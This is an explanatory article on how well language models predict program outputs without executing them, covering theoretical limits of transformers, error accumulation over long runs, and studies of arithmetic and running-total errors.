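# How well neural networks predict the outputs of programs they cannot run

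## What it means to predict a program without running it

A computer program is a list of instructions, and people normally learn what it returns by running it. Output prediction means trying to state the result without running the program. A programmer who reads a short function can usually tell what it will print, and an engineer can often guess a simulation's approximate result before running it. Researchers now give the same task to neural networks, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They show the model a program and an input, ask for the output, and compare the answer with what the program actually returns. The task suits experiments because researchers can generate as many new programs as they need and check every answer exactly.

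A predictor may be unable to run a program for several reasons. Often experimenters impose the restriction. The program would finish in a millisecond, but they give the model no code interpreter, calculator or search. They may still let it reason in writing. In other cases the program is available, but running it takes more computation than the predictor can use, as with a climate simulation that occupies a supercomputer for weeks. Engineers then often build a surrogate, a model that approximates the program's output with less computation. Sometimes the predictor has only a description. Someone who forecasts the result of a machine-learning experiment from a paragraph about its method has neither the code nor the data, so they could not run the experiment even with unlimited computing power.

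If a program uses no randomness, its complete code and input determine its output, so any error by a predictor that has both is a failure to work it out. A description of the program usually leaves more than one output possible, so even a perfect reasoner with only the description would sometimes be wrong.

### How a language model gets to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes in detail. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted mixture of the vectors at its own and earlier positions. A small feed-forward network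 then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a new token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A single run of the network is called a forward pass. The network's designers fix the number of layers in advance, so for a text of a given length it does the same amount of computation whether the next token completes a nursery rhyme or gives the output of a billion-step program.

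This limits how long a chain of dependent steps one pass can carry out. A layer can do many computations in parallel, but a step that needs an earlier step's result has to wait for a later layer. Theorists make the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Circuits in this class may grow with the input, and each gate may take any number of inputs, but the longest path from input to output stays the same length however large the input gets. Such circuits can add up a list of numbers, but they probably can't follow an arbitrary program for as many steps as its input is long. This is uncertain because, as of August 2026, nobody had proved that TC0 is smaller than polynomial time, the class of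 problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. A deeper network can manage a longer chain, but any given network has a length beyond which one pass is not enough.

A model can do more serial computation if it writes intermediate text before its answer, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. Without such text, the network's depth limits the number of serial computations, but T intermediate steps raise that number to T, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). The gain depends on how much the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while a number that grows in proportion to the length adds more on sequential problems. With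 no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

In the proofs of that last result, the transformer runs a program in writing by recording the machine's history one step at a time, without ever writing out the tape itself. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up all the past head movements to get the current position. It then finds the last time the head was in that position and reads what the machine wrote there.

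These results concern what a network could compute with the right weights, which training may not find. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked several very large models to look up numbers in a list and give their sum without written reasoning. None could reliably handle more than six numbers. A circuit of constant depth can do this task, so the theoretical limit evidently did not cause the failures.

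Still, models compute a fair amount inside the forward pass, and the amount is growing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on questions from 43 benchmarks, with no written reasoning allowed before the answer. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes with pencil, paper and calculator. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year. The three-minute figure is rough because a language model estimated the human times for some benchmarks, and some questions test recall more than reasoning.

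*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of fairly easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when meaningless filler, such as a string of counting numbers, came before the answer. The filler carries no intermediate results, so it cannot have added serial steps. Presumably it let the layers work at more positions in parallel.

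In practice, a model does some of its computation in writing and some inside the forward pass. For example, when it writes "after the loop, x is 48", it records one step of its reasoning but does the arithmetic that produces 48 inside the network.

### Programs with a shortcut and programs without one

Another way to reach an answer is to use a shortcut, which gets a program's result in far fewer steps than running it takes. For example, a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n performs a million additions when n is one million, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, with one addition, one multiplication and a halving. A model that recognises the loop can use the formula instead, and finding the answer for a trillion then takes hardly more computation than for a hundred.

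A program might apply a hash function a million times, using each output as the next input. A hash function scrambles its input into a fixed-length string of bits, and changing one bit of the input changes the output beyond recognition. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2019) studied such repeated computations in *Verifiable Delay Functions* because they wanted tasks that reliably take a long time. They call a function sequential if nobody, even with a great many processors, has more than a negligible chance of getting its output noticeably sooner than by working step by step. They write that it is "widely believed" that repeating a standard hash function such as SHA-256 has this property, but the proofs hold only in an idealised setting that treats the hash function as a black box with random outputs. With the plain repeated hash, checking somebody else's answer also means doing the whole computation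 again.

This puts the answer far out of reach for a model without tools. SHA-256 works in 64 rounds, so a million applications take 64 million rounds. Even if a model could write out each round in a single token, which is far fewer than it would need, the text would be 250 times as long as the 256,000-token limit that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example for real models.

Whether a shortcut is available can also depend on what the predictor knows. Suppose a program squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. No fast method is known for predicting the result without knowing the primes, but someone who knows them can simplify the calculation beforehand and skip almost all of the squarings. Cryptographers use this in time-lock puzzles. Boneh and colleagues explain that the setter prepares such a puzzle using a secret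 that the solver lacks.

Most real programs fall between the sum and the hash, with part of the run following a pattern and part having to be worked through step by step. A correct answer alone does not show whether the model traced the run or used a shortcut, so experimenters have good reason to vary the length of the computation. A model that traces the run has another chance to make an error at each added step, while a formula works as well for a long loop as for a short one.

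### What theory rules out and what it leaves open

No predictor can have a shortcut for every program. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Rice's theorem later extended this result to every yes-or-no question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for every program.

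The halting problem, however, concerns programs with no time limit, and most programs whose output anyone wants to know do stop. For these, the issue is how long prediction takes. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues against treating efficiency as a mere practical detail once something is known to be computable. He is surely right about output prediction, because a method that takes as long as running the program does not count as prediction.

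The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that a computer can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. For example, some problems can be solved in n² steps on an input of length n, but not in n steps. To see why, suppose a predictor could correctly determine, for every program, whether it will answer yes within a certain time limit, and could do so in much less time than the limit allows. Then one could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no predictor that fast, including a neural network, can be right about every program.

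The theorems leave open how often a predictor can be right, because they guarantee only that it fails on at least one program. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved that for one common type of Turing machine, an algorithm can decide halting for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs get larger. This works because the tape in their model has a left end, and almost every randomly chosen program soon runs off it. They admit that the argument fails for tapes that are endless in both directions, and they compare their result to C++, where nearly all programs would be trivial if one counted those with syntax errors. A success rate over "most programs" depends heavily on how one samples the programs, including in benchmarks for language models.

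A prediction can also be a probability instead of a definite answer. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay assume a probability distribution over running times and show how to compute a time limit for any small chance one chooses. A program still running after that limit has less than the chosen chance of ever stopping.

Language models do well at predicting whether more ordinary programs terminate. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition, asking whether each one stops on all possible inputs. GPT-5, a model from 2025, reached an F1 score of 0.98 on the programs that stop and 0.97 on those that may not. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds; 1 is perfect.) The programs are public,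 so some may have been in its training data. GPT-5 was much weaker at proving its answers. For each program it predicted could run forever, it also had to describe an endless path through the code, and an automatic checker accepted only 41% of the descriptions that came with correct predictions. Performance also fell as the programs got longer.

### How errors add up over a long run

Where no shortcut exists, the predictor has to carry out the steps, and then the length of the run matters a great deal. A simple model shows how much. Let p be the step accuracy, the chance that the predictor gets any single step right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting two in a row right is p × p, and the chance of an error-free run of t steps is p^t. To find the length at which this chance falls to a chosen level s, set p^t = s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives t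 × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where H is what Sinha and colleagues call the horizon length. They normally set s at 50%. For a step accuracy of 0.99, the formula gives −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For 0.999 it gives about 693.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | about 10 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | about 105 |
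| 0.9999 | about 6,931 | about 1,054 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a tenfold cut in errors lengthens the horizon tenfold. The same small gain in accuracy therefore adds far more steps when p is already high. Raising p from 0.990 to 0.991 adds about 8 steps, while raising it from 0.998 to 0.999 adds about 347 and doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. For an even chance of predicting the result of the million hashes, the predictor could make only one error in about 1.4 million steps, even if each application counted as a single step.

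The model assumes that step accuracy is constant, errors are independent, and the predictor never corrects itself, so a single mistake makes the whole run fail. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for the derivation. In their experiments, step accuracy did not stay constant.

The formula can also be wrong when some programs are harder than others. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of the programs in a test and has a step accuracy of 0.98 on the other half. The average is 0.99, so the formula predicts almost no correct runs at 700 steps. But about 50% would be correct, because the model never fails on the easy half. A curve that flattens out at long lengths may therefore reflect a mix of easy and hard programs, and is little evidence of how the model handles any one of them.

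A model can also get a step wrong and still give the right final answer. A later line may overwrite the faulty value, or the output may be a yes or no that the model gets right half the time by luck. So p^t is the chance of getting every step right, and the share of correct final answers can be higher.

### What a predictor can aim at

The difficulty of prediction also depends on what kind of answer is required. Suppose a program simulates an epidemic in a city. A predictor might give the exact number of people infected on day 100, which is either right or wrong. It might give a rough number, such as 40,000, which is scored by its distance from the true number. This distance is often measured as a ratio, because an error of 1,000 is serious in a total of 2,000 but negligible in a total of two million. The predictor might give only the direction of a change, such as that closing the schools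 lowers the total. Or it might give a probability, such as an 80% chance that the hospitals run out of beds.

Scores on these targets are not comparable. If both directions are equally common, random guesses are right half the time, so 70% is a modest score for predicting direction, but it would be impressive for predicting exact five-digit numbers, which random guesses almost never get right. When one answer is more common than the other, a predictor can beat 50% by always giving that answer. In the collection that Sultan and colleagues used, 65.6% of the programs terminate, so a predictor that always answered "terminates" would be right about two times in three without reading any code.

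Probabilistic predictions have to be judged over many forecasts, because an 80% chance is compatible with either outcome. One common test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the predictions are right. Calibration alone is not enough. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance that the first bit of the millionth hash is a 1, for every starting input, will be very well calibrated without being able to tell which inputs produce a 1.

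Predicting a rough feature of a program's output is often easier than predicting the exact output. The approximate size of a simulated epidemic may follow from a few quantities, such as how many people each patient infects, without tracing who infected whom. But this depends on the program having some large-scale regularity. A good hash function has no known regularity that a predictor could exploit, so guessing one bit of its output without running it is no better than tossing a coin.

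## Adding and multiplying long numbers

Addition is one of the simplest programs whose output a model can try to predict, and experimenters can lengthen the computation one digit at a time. Each column takes one small step, so any failure on a long sum comes from the number of steps rather than their difficulty.

In *AI-rithmetic*, a study from Google, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) drew 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers in a pair having that length. The prompt asked for the sum and added "Write just the answer." They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with a code interpreter. They graded leniently, ignoring commas and, if a reply contained several numbers, using the one closest to the true sum.

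Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for every model without a code interpreter, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Rewording the prompt did not help much. With the interpreter, Gemini usually wrote a short Python script and did far better, though it sometimes did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

The instruction to write just the answer restricts only the visible reply. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can still reason in hidden text, and the paper doesn't report their reasoning settings. Even a model that doesn't reason first uses one forward pass for each token of the answer, so a long sum takes many. The results therefore show how often ordinary users would have got a wrong sum from these models in 2025, but they are weaker evidence of what a model can compute in a single pass.

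### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had slipped sideways. Here is a correct sum on the left, and on the right the same sum with the second number one place too far to the right:

```
  555555          555555
+ 123456        +  123456
  ------          -------
  679011          5679006
```

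Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum shifted like this by up to ten places in either direction. A random wrong answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

A close carry error happens in a column that only just produces a carry, or only just fails to. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, so a 1 carries over and the answer is 30. A model that misses the carry writes 2 as the first digit. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9 and nothing carries, but a model that carries anyway writes 3 as the first digit instead of 2. People working on paper avoid this difficulty because they start with the units and know each carry before they need it. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out each carry before writing the digits to the right.

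Together the two kinds account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's were mostly close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Few answers fitted both descriptions. Across all the models, 8,081 fitted only the first, 9,347 only the second, and 543 both. A close carry error usually leaves most of the other digits intact, whereas a shift by one place makes nearly every digit wrong and can make the answer about ten times too large.

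Misalignment seems to be related to tokens, the pieces into which a model's tokenizer cuts text. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. The most common shift also appears to match the length of one full token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which both appear to use three-digit groups, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read one digit at a time, most often shifted it by one. However, the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help, and that the errors come from mixing long and short ones.

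Errors on close carries look more random. If a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability p, the constant-error formula gives it a (1 − p)^n chance of correctly adding a sum with n of them. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so with p at 1%, the model would get a 100-digit sum right about 82% of the time.

To test this, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and recorded how many of those carries each model got right before its first error. They had chosen p to match the overall error rate, so only the positions of the first errors could test the formula. These positions were distributed much as they would be if the errors were independent. The fit was best for Gemma 3. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, consistent with their generally better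 accuracy on the lowest digits.

### Carries as noisy measurements

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) investigated why a network would have trouble telling 9 from 10. They looked inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while it added three 10-digit numbers. They propose that the network estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and then rounds it down to a whole number to get the carry.

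For a given column, let r₁ be the sum of the digits one place to the right, r₂ the sum two places to the right, and so on. The carry potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. Take 123 + 392 + 136. To write the hundreds digit, the model needs the carry from the tens and units. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and with the carry they give 6. The full answer is 651.

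On the noisy quantisation account, the network's estimate of Φ contains some random noise. A small error doesn't change the carry when Φ is 1.51, because anything from 1 up to 2 rounds down to 1, but when Φ is 1.98 a small upward error changes the carry from 1 to 2. Errors should therefore be concentrated where Φ is close to a whole number and be very rare halfway between. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in 10,000 sums, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted the errors best. With that much noise, the chance of a wrong carry is about 34% when Φ is 1.98 and practically zero when it is 1.5.

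The account fits the Google results well. In a sum of two numbers, a column that comes to 9 gives its neighbour a carry potential between 0.9 and 1, and a column that comes to 10 gives one between 1 and 1.1, so close carries are the cases near the threshold. If the account is right, some close carries are also riskier than others. With noise of 0.05, a potential of 0.90 would lead to a wrong carry about 2% of the time, and a potential of 0.99 about 42% of the time. The single p that Bie and colleagues fitted would then be an average over easy and hard cases. This is a guess, since the noise was measured in one small model on a different kind of sum.

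Wen and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular quantity from the network's internal vectors, and found that they could read the column's own sum and the incoming carry separately. When they computed each digit from the two probes' readings, 86.7% of digits were right. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the column reading with the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry reading is evidently the larger source of error. They could also change the digit the model wrote by pushing its internal vector toward a higher or lower carry, and vectors near a threshold needed a smaller push.

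### Why multiplication is harder

To multiply 47 by 36 on paper, one computes two partial products, 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, and adds them to get 1,692. Working column by column shows what each digit of the answer depends on:

- Units: 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
- Tens: 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45, plus the carried 4, makes 49. Write 9 and carry 4.
- Hundreds: 4 × 3 = 12, plus the carried 4, makes 16. Write 6 and carry the 1, which becomes the first digit.

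Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two 20-digit numbers need 400 single-digit products, while adding them takes 20 columns. Multiplication also produces larger carries than adding two numbers, where the carry is never more than 1. In 99 × 99, for example, the tens column adds up to 170, so 17 is carried to the hundreds column.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, score the difficulty of a multiplication problem by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of non-zero digits. The score for 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16, and for two five-digit numbers without zeros it is 100. Accuracy fell steadily as the score rose and was often close to zero above 100. Accuracy depended somewhat on whether the problem was presented as text, a picture or speech, but the models recognised the numbers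 correctly in all three formats more than 99% of the time, so most of the failures were errors in calculation.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) trained a very small transformer, with two layers, on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The network saw only questions and answers, with the digits written units first to make carrying easier. It got fewer than 1% of test products completely right. About 81% of individual digits were correct, but it never learned the four middle ones, which are hard because their columns combine the most partial products and also depend on all the lower columns. A network with 12 layers did no better.

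The same two-layer network reached 100% with a different training method, called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included all the partial products and running totals between the question and the answer. The researchers then deleted eight tokens of this working at each stage until none was left. By the end, the network answered directly, evidently doing the working internally. Bai and colleagues found that the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text. The second layer then collected the results needed for the current digit of the answer.

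In a third version of the training, Bai and colleagues used no written steps. They only added a penalty whenever the correct running total for each column (49 for the tens in the example above) could not be read from the network's second layer. The network then reached 99% accuracy. So two layers can do four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training lacked some pressure to keep track of the intermediate results. Ordinary training does not always fail, though. Bai and colleagues mention a much larger model, with two billion parameters, that reached 95% after fine-tuning on multiplication.

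They blame long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on input digits far away in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this. It argues that the distances come from writing the problem on one line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with just 321 parameters can learn to multiply. The distances are still real for language models, which read text in one line, but the grid shows that multiplication itself does not require them.

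### Right size, wrong digit

When a neural network gets a multiplication wrong, its answer is often close to the right one. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, ranging from pairs of one-digit numbers to three-digit by four-digit numbers. The models had to answer directly, in at most ten tokens. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average.

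When the model wrote a wrong tens digit, that digit had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Guessing would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. A typical error would be to answer 1,672 instead of 1,692 for 47 × 36, which is about 1.2% too low. The pattern disappeared in the highest columns, the ten thousands and hundred thousands, where most wrong digits were off by one.

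Bolton and colleagues found that the noisy quantisation account fits these errors worse than a flat line does. They suspect that multiplication mixes together too many partial products and carries to leave a clean pattern around whole numbers.

The way networks represent numbers helps explain the parity result. A digit can be identified by whether it is even or odd and by its remainder after division by 5. For example, 9 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 4. Bai and colleagues found roughly this arrangement in the network that learned multiplication. Its internal vectors placed the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The network that failed to learn multiplication showed no such arrangement. If a network gets the parity right but the remainder wrong, it will write a wrong digit of the right parity.

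The size of an answer can come from yet another part of the computation. Bolton and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models represent numbers with waves of different lengths. Long waves, which change slowly as the number grows, carry its approximate size, and short ones carry exact remainders. Different parts of the network handled size and remainders, so a model could get the size of a product right and still get a digit wrong.

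I would not lean too heavily on the 1.1%, though.

A wrong tens digit changes a four-digit product by at most 90, so any model that gets the leading digits right will be off by a small percentage, however it computes them. The parity pattern is better evidence that models compute some properties of a digit separately from others, but it may be peculiar to one model family. It was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B (69.5%) and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (67.9%), and Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B stayed at chance. Those two got fewer than 30% of the products right, so they may have been guessing. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers and left the search for dials inside the models to later work.

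### With and without written reasoning

Some large models can multiply four-digit numbers without any written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B was shown ten example questions with answers and got 90.6% of these products right when it had to answer immediately. It solved almost no problems that nested five to seven arithmetic operations.

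A model that writes out its reasoning can still fail if one of its steps is too large. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that wrote out its partial products before answering. For 983 × 43, it correctly computed terms such as 900 × 40 = 36,000. It then had to sum as many as nine such terms in one step, without subtotals, and it scored 0% on multi-digit products. The same network could add two numbers almost perfectly.

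Current frontier models do much better than those in the Google study. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 31 October 2026. It gave them 220 problems, 20 at each length, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. All but the smallest model ran only with written reasoning, mostly at the highest setting, and each reply could use up to 32,768 tokens. The table shows how many answers out of 20 six of the models got right at each length.

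| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 10-digit products | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The top three models made no errors on any product or on any sum of up to 100 digits, the longest that Bie and colleagues tried. Part of the improvement may come from the high reasoning settings and a prompt that did not ask for just the answer. Twenty problems is also a small sample, so a model that gets them all right could still have a true error rate above 10% at that length.

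GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, or about one for every 9,000 columns. These errors and Claude Opus 5.5's four were all complete answers that looked just like the correct ones. Most of Gemini's failures were easier to spot, because 9 of its 13 replies ran out of tokens.

Working through a long multiplication in writing takes far more tokens than answering directly. The product of two 20-digit numbers has at most 40 digits, so a direct answer takes about 40 tokens or fewer. Writing out the 400 single-digit products at ten tokens each would take 4,000 tokens, before adding them up. On these problems, gpt-oss-120b reached its limit of 32,768 tokens, over 800 times the length of a direct answer, in 17 of 20 attempts. Mohsenvand reports how many replies hit the limit but not how long the successful ones were, so it is unclear how many tokens the best models usually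 use.

Qwen3.5-0.8B was the only model tested both with and without written reasoning, and it did worse with it. When it answered directly, it solved 23 of the 220 problems, including 15 of the 20 two-digit products. With written reasoning, it solved three and used up its budget on the other 217. A model this small apparently cannot carry out a long calculation reliably, so writing more gives it more chances to make a mistake.

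*LLM Mental Math* (2025), a smaller, informal check, also found a large improvement since 2025. A programmer who publishes as sanand0 asked models for the same seven products five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the update of 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. No model had solved the largest product in May 2025, but that comparison is unreliable because the earlier run checked answers against a value that JavaScript had rounded. The digits of that product also follow a memorable pattern, so the answer may well appear in training data, and Mohsenvand's random problems are therefore stronger evidence.

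Mohsenvand mainly wanted to build a small network that makes no arithmetic errors at any length. He trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that had solved 23 problems, to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic one step at a time. At each step, it receives only three cells of a sheet, such as two digits and a carry, and produces the next digit and carry. Only 2,446 such inputs can occur, and the trained network got every one of them right. Because each step depends only on those three cells, the network's steps are correct for numbers of any length, and it solved all 220 problems. An ordinary program keeps the sheet and gives the network the cells for each step, so the network has help that a model answering on its own lacks.

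Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can guarantee that a model will be right on every longer problem if it can see its earlier steps, as it does in ordinary written reasoning. Such a model could pass every test up to 1,000 digits and still fail at 1,001.

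## Keeping a running total over thousands of steps

In a long addition, the model has the whole problem in front of it from the start. Many programs instead update one value again and again, and each update depends on the last. Sinha and colleagues, who derived the horizon-length formula, built an experiment around a very simple program of this kind. They gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, and then named words from it, one per turn. The model had to look up the number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. It needed no outside knowledge, since the dictionary was in the prompt, and no plan, since the experimenters chose the words. With numbers from their sample prompt, four turns go like this:

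| Turn | Word | Its number | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 |

They scored each run in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs without a mistake so far. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model updated its own last total correctly. Suppose the model answers 58 on the second turn, which is off by one, and −6 on the third. The third turn counts as correct because 58 − 64 = −6, even though the total is still off by one.

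The first tests used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which had to answer directly. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to cause that drop, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect start. Turn accuracy in fact declined over the run. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect at the start.

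Neither half of the step is hard. When the models only had to look up words, or only had to add two numbers, they stayed nearly perfect over long runs. When they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, accuracy slipped slowly, and it fell much faster once they had to look up the numbers as well. The weak point seems to be keeping track of a changing value while doing something else. (Qwen3-8B also lost marks for a different reason. It sometimes wrote out a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" where the rules allowed only the total.)

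### Why accuracy falls during a run

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes, and in an ordinary run both happen at once. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors must be the cause, because the length stays the same.

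They found both effects. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further with each increase in the share of planted errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning. Using larger models fixed only the first effect. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors increased.

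A plausible cause is that much of a language model's training consists of predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains correct examples for the model to imitate.

Self-conditioning also occurs in tasks other than running totals. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar intervention on long written answers, in which earlier errors and greater length each lowered later accuracy. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models working as agents received a record of a tool call that had just failed, with its error message, and all six became more likely to make the same call again. They repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure, and most of the effect came from the call's presence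 in the text.

A single error can also make later totals wrong without causing new errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one by one and number each answer. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never miscounted. Serval then added ten to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps. The uncorrected runs would still score well on turn accuracy after the planted error, since each number was one more than the last. Self-conditioning is a separate problem in which the updates themselves go wrong more often.

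Serval also found that a block of irrelevant text before each record made the count fail in every run. At step 100 these prompts were only about 14% longer than the originals, so the interruptions probably mattered more than the added length.

### What written reasoning changes

Written reasoning removed self-conditioning, but only in models trained to use it. Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error test on Qwen3 models in their thinking mode, which developers train with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Gemma 3 models that were only told to think step by step still became less accurate when earlier answers were wrong. That comparison is less reliable because the experimenters had to invent reasoning as well as answers for all the earlier turns.

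The difference has two likely causes. Reinforcement learning may weaken the habit of continuing a text in the most probable way. The thinking models also did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, which the software deleted, so they may have approached each turn afresh. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, offer some support for the role of training. They inserted artificial mistakes into worked solutions and trained models to correct them, without much success. The models often repeated their own mistakes even after noticing them. The artificial mistakes differed from the models' own, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model practise on mistakes it makes itself.

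Another remedy is to show the model only its most recent turns, which helped Gemma 3 12B stay accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues tried it. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. It would fail for a program that needs a value it stored 200 lines earlier. Asking a model to check its previous total at every turn gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window and introduced new mistakes.

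### How many steps fit in one reply

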